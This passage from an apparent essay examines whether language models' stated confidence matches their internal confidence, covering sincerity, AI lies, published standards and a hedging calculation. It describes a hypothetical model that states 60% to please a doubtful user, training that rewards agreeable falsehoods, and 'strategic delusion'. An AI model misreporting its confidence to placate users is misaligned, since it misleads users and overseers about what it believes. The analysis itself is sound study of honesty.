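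Keeling and Street add that chance affects any sampled report. A model with a confidence of 0.70 might write "70%" half the time, "60%" a quarter of the time and "80%" a quarter of the time. A single report would be off by 5 percentage points on average. People's reports vary too, and Keeling and Street accept that the most common of many reports might indicate the underlying confidence. Random variation of this size makes a report less precise, but the report still depends on the underlying confidence.

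The fourth premise allows stated confidence to change, and a model that becomes less sure after a good objection should say so. The premise fails when stated confidence changes but internal confidence does not. This seems to have happened with Qwen2.5-7B, whose stated confidence fell when a user agreed with it, while its average P(True) barely changed. P(True) may be the wrong measure of the model's confidence, but that would not explain why models given Dai and Wang's unusual rating scales kept writing familiar numbers instead of adjusting to the new endpoints. Larger models give more consistent ratings when the request is reworded, so the premise is closer to true for some models than for others.

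### What the hearer takes it to mean

When a model says "likely" and the word matches its internal probability, the statement can be sincere even if it misleads a reader who takes it to mean a higher probability. Sincerity is a weaker defense for a developer who knows how readers interpret the word and trains the model to use it anyway.

Percentages avoid this ambiguity but don't show how firm the estimate is. Evans and colleagues distinguish a probabilistic claim from an unconfident one. Someone who claims to have weighed all the evidence and found that God is exactly 72% likely to exist is stating a probability with great confidence, which discourages the listener from looking further. Someone who says "about 70%, but I've hardly looked into it" encourages the listener to check. If a model says only "70%", the listener can't tell whether the estimate is firm or tentative.

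Listeners may also be unsure whether a statement is about the speaker or the world. Evans and colleagues worry that people could take "I think the sun is bright today" as a claim about the sun while evaluators check it only as a claim about the system's beliefs. They suggest that if users cannot learn the difference, evaluators should treat the sentence as a claim about the sun, unless the system has clearly disavowed that meaning.

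### Four cases

A model could take its confidence from a table of question types. The way Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 could encourage this, because the confidence labels depended on the type of problem. They acknowledge that even "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence label. They also found that meaningless names for the confidence levels worked slightly better than words such as "lowest", so GPT-3 did not need the words' ordinary meanings.

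Such a model might give "100" a probability of 0.99, state 30% confidence, and then use the answer without checking it. The 30% describes its record on similar problems, not its confidence in this answer. Binder and colleagues similarly argue that the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" is probably not introspective if the model learned it from negative feedback, because another model could draw the same conclusion from that feedback. Stating 30% can still be honest if the user knows it is a track record. It would be a report of confidence only if the table also shaped the model's behavior, for example by making it check this answer as carefully as others it rated 30%.

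If a model says it is 95% confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and every internal measure agrees, the model is honest but wrong. Evans and colleagues call a system honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods. They prefer to set standards for truthfulness, partly because a standard of honesty leaves a loophole. If training rewards both honesty and a particular false statement, a system can get both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. They call this strategic delusion. A developer could also cause it deliberately, and a faithfulness score would not detect it in either case.

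In another case, a program changes the model's "95%" to "70%" before the user sees it, because answers marked 95% have been right 70% of the time. The new number is more useful, but the model did not report it. If the program applies a fixed conversion, the displayed number still depends on what the model stated. If a probe supplies the number, the display is closer to a measurement of the model than to a self-report. This is true even when the program steers the model into writing "70%" itself, as Miao and Ungar's method does. In each case, the developer is responsible for telling users where the number comes from.

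Finally, suppose a model says 60% to please a doubtful user while its internal probability stays at 95%. The report is dishonest because the model chose the number for its effect on the user. Measuring the gap between the two numbers cannot establish this, because an honest report could show the same gap. Under Wagner and Abend's best-guess policy, a model can give an answer a high probability without being sure of it, and a user's doubt can be a good reason to lower the stated confidence.

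### Unfaithful reports and lies

People usually define a lie as an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe. A report can be unfaithful without being a lie, for example if it results from random sampling or a habit of writing "95". Because it was unclear in 2021 how to ascribe beliefs to most AI systems, Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. This definition does not refer to intent. Training can select for such statements, for instance by rewarding a model for agreeing with users.

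They suggest making the definition more precise by considering how the statement would change if circumstances were slightly different. A lie would closely follow what benefits the speaker and hardly follow the facts. The same idea can be applied to confidence, with the model's internal confidence as the relevant fact. Here are two invented models:

| Internal confidence | User's attitude | Faithful model | Pleasing model |
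|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | trusting | 95% | 95% |
| 0.95 | doubtful | 95% | 60% |
| 0.60 | trusting | 60% | 95% |
| 0.60 | doubtful | 60% | 60% |

The faithful model and the pleasing model differ only when the user's attitude does not match the model's internal confidence. If users were doubtful mainly when the model was unsure, the pleasing model would look faithful in most conversations. Researchers therefore have to vary the user's attitude independently of the model's confidence. Even then, they would not detect a model that always says 95%, because its answer changes with neither the user's attitude nor its internal confidence. If the model learned to do this because human raters preferred confident answers, researchers could discover that only by changing the training.

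Evidence of intent would have to show that the model chose the number based on an expectation about the user. For example, when the model writes "60%", some internal state should still represent 95% confidence and guide its other behavior, such as whether it checks the answer. Changing the model's representation of what the user wants, without changing that state, should change the stated number. Telling the model that the user will never see the number should also change it, whereas a learned reflex to lower the number after any expression of doubt would probably persist. A written plan to placate the user would also be evidence if altering the plan altered the number. The pushback experiments show that stated confidence and internal measures can diverge, but they do not test for intent in this way.

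### Published standards for expressing confidence

Evans and colleagues want AI systems to be well calibrated and open about the limits of their knowledge, but they consider this too vague to enforce. They propose a narrower standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. Evaluators could apply this standard without knowing what a model believes. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true could still violate it if the wording suggests much more confidence than the statement deserves. On unsettled questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, they would penalize overconfident claims and allow sufficiently tentative ones. They expect developers to have a reason to limit hedging, since users dislike constant caveats.

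Under Lin and colleagues' much more demanding definition, an honest model can communicate everything it represents internally and does not misrepresent any of it. A model that never asserted anything it did not believe would still fail if its hidden states represented doubts it could not express.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behavior the company wants Claude models to have, calls for both calibration and faithfulness. Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". If Claude were certain that Sydney was the capital of Australia, it would fail the first requirement however it worded its answer, and could meet the second only by sounding certain. To meet both, its confidence would have to change. The second requirement also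 assumes that Claude has a confidence to convey, which is the first premise of the argument for self-report.

Anthropic also rules out white lies and deliberately vague answers meant to placate people, so saying 60% just to please a user would violate its standard. These rules apply only to sincere assertions, so "certainly" in a persuasive essay a user requested is not a claim about Claude's confidence.

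OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's equivalent document, tells its models to be forthright about their confidence and not to make intentionally untrue statements, including white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them. The unacceptable reply begins "I'm sure she'll forgive you", which expresses false confidence to comfort the user. By default, models should express uncertainty in phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only on request. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that an August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

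The 2025 version recommends expressing uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and being more explicit when the stakes are high. A model with a confidence of 0.90 in both an answer about a drug dose and an answer about a film might therefore hedge only the first. This advice is sensible, but it makes the wording depend on the stakes as well as on internal confidence. A reader could not infer from the missing hedge that the model was more confident about the film.

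OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking does not determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4 points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected scores are

$$\text{confident: } 2p-4(1-p)=6p-4 \qquad \text{hedged: } p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

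The model should then decline to answer when $p$ is below 0.50, hedge between 0.50 and 0.75, and answer plainly above that. With a probability of 0.70 for Canberra, it should hedge. If a confident wrong answer loses only 1.5 points, the ranking stays the same but hedging is never the best choice, so the model should answer plainly when $p$ is above about 0.43 and otherwise decline. OpenAI adds that the ranking does not mean models should avoid expressing uncertainty, but whether training rewards them for expressing it depends on the size of the penalties.
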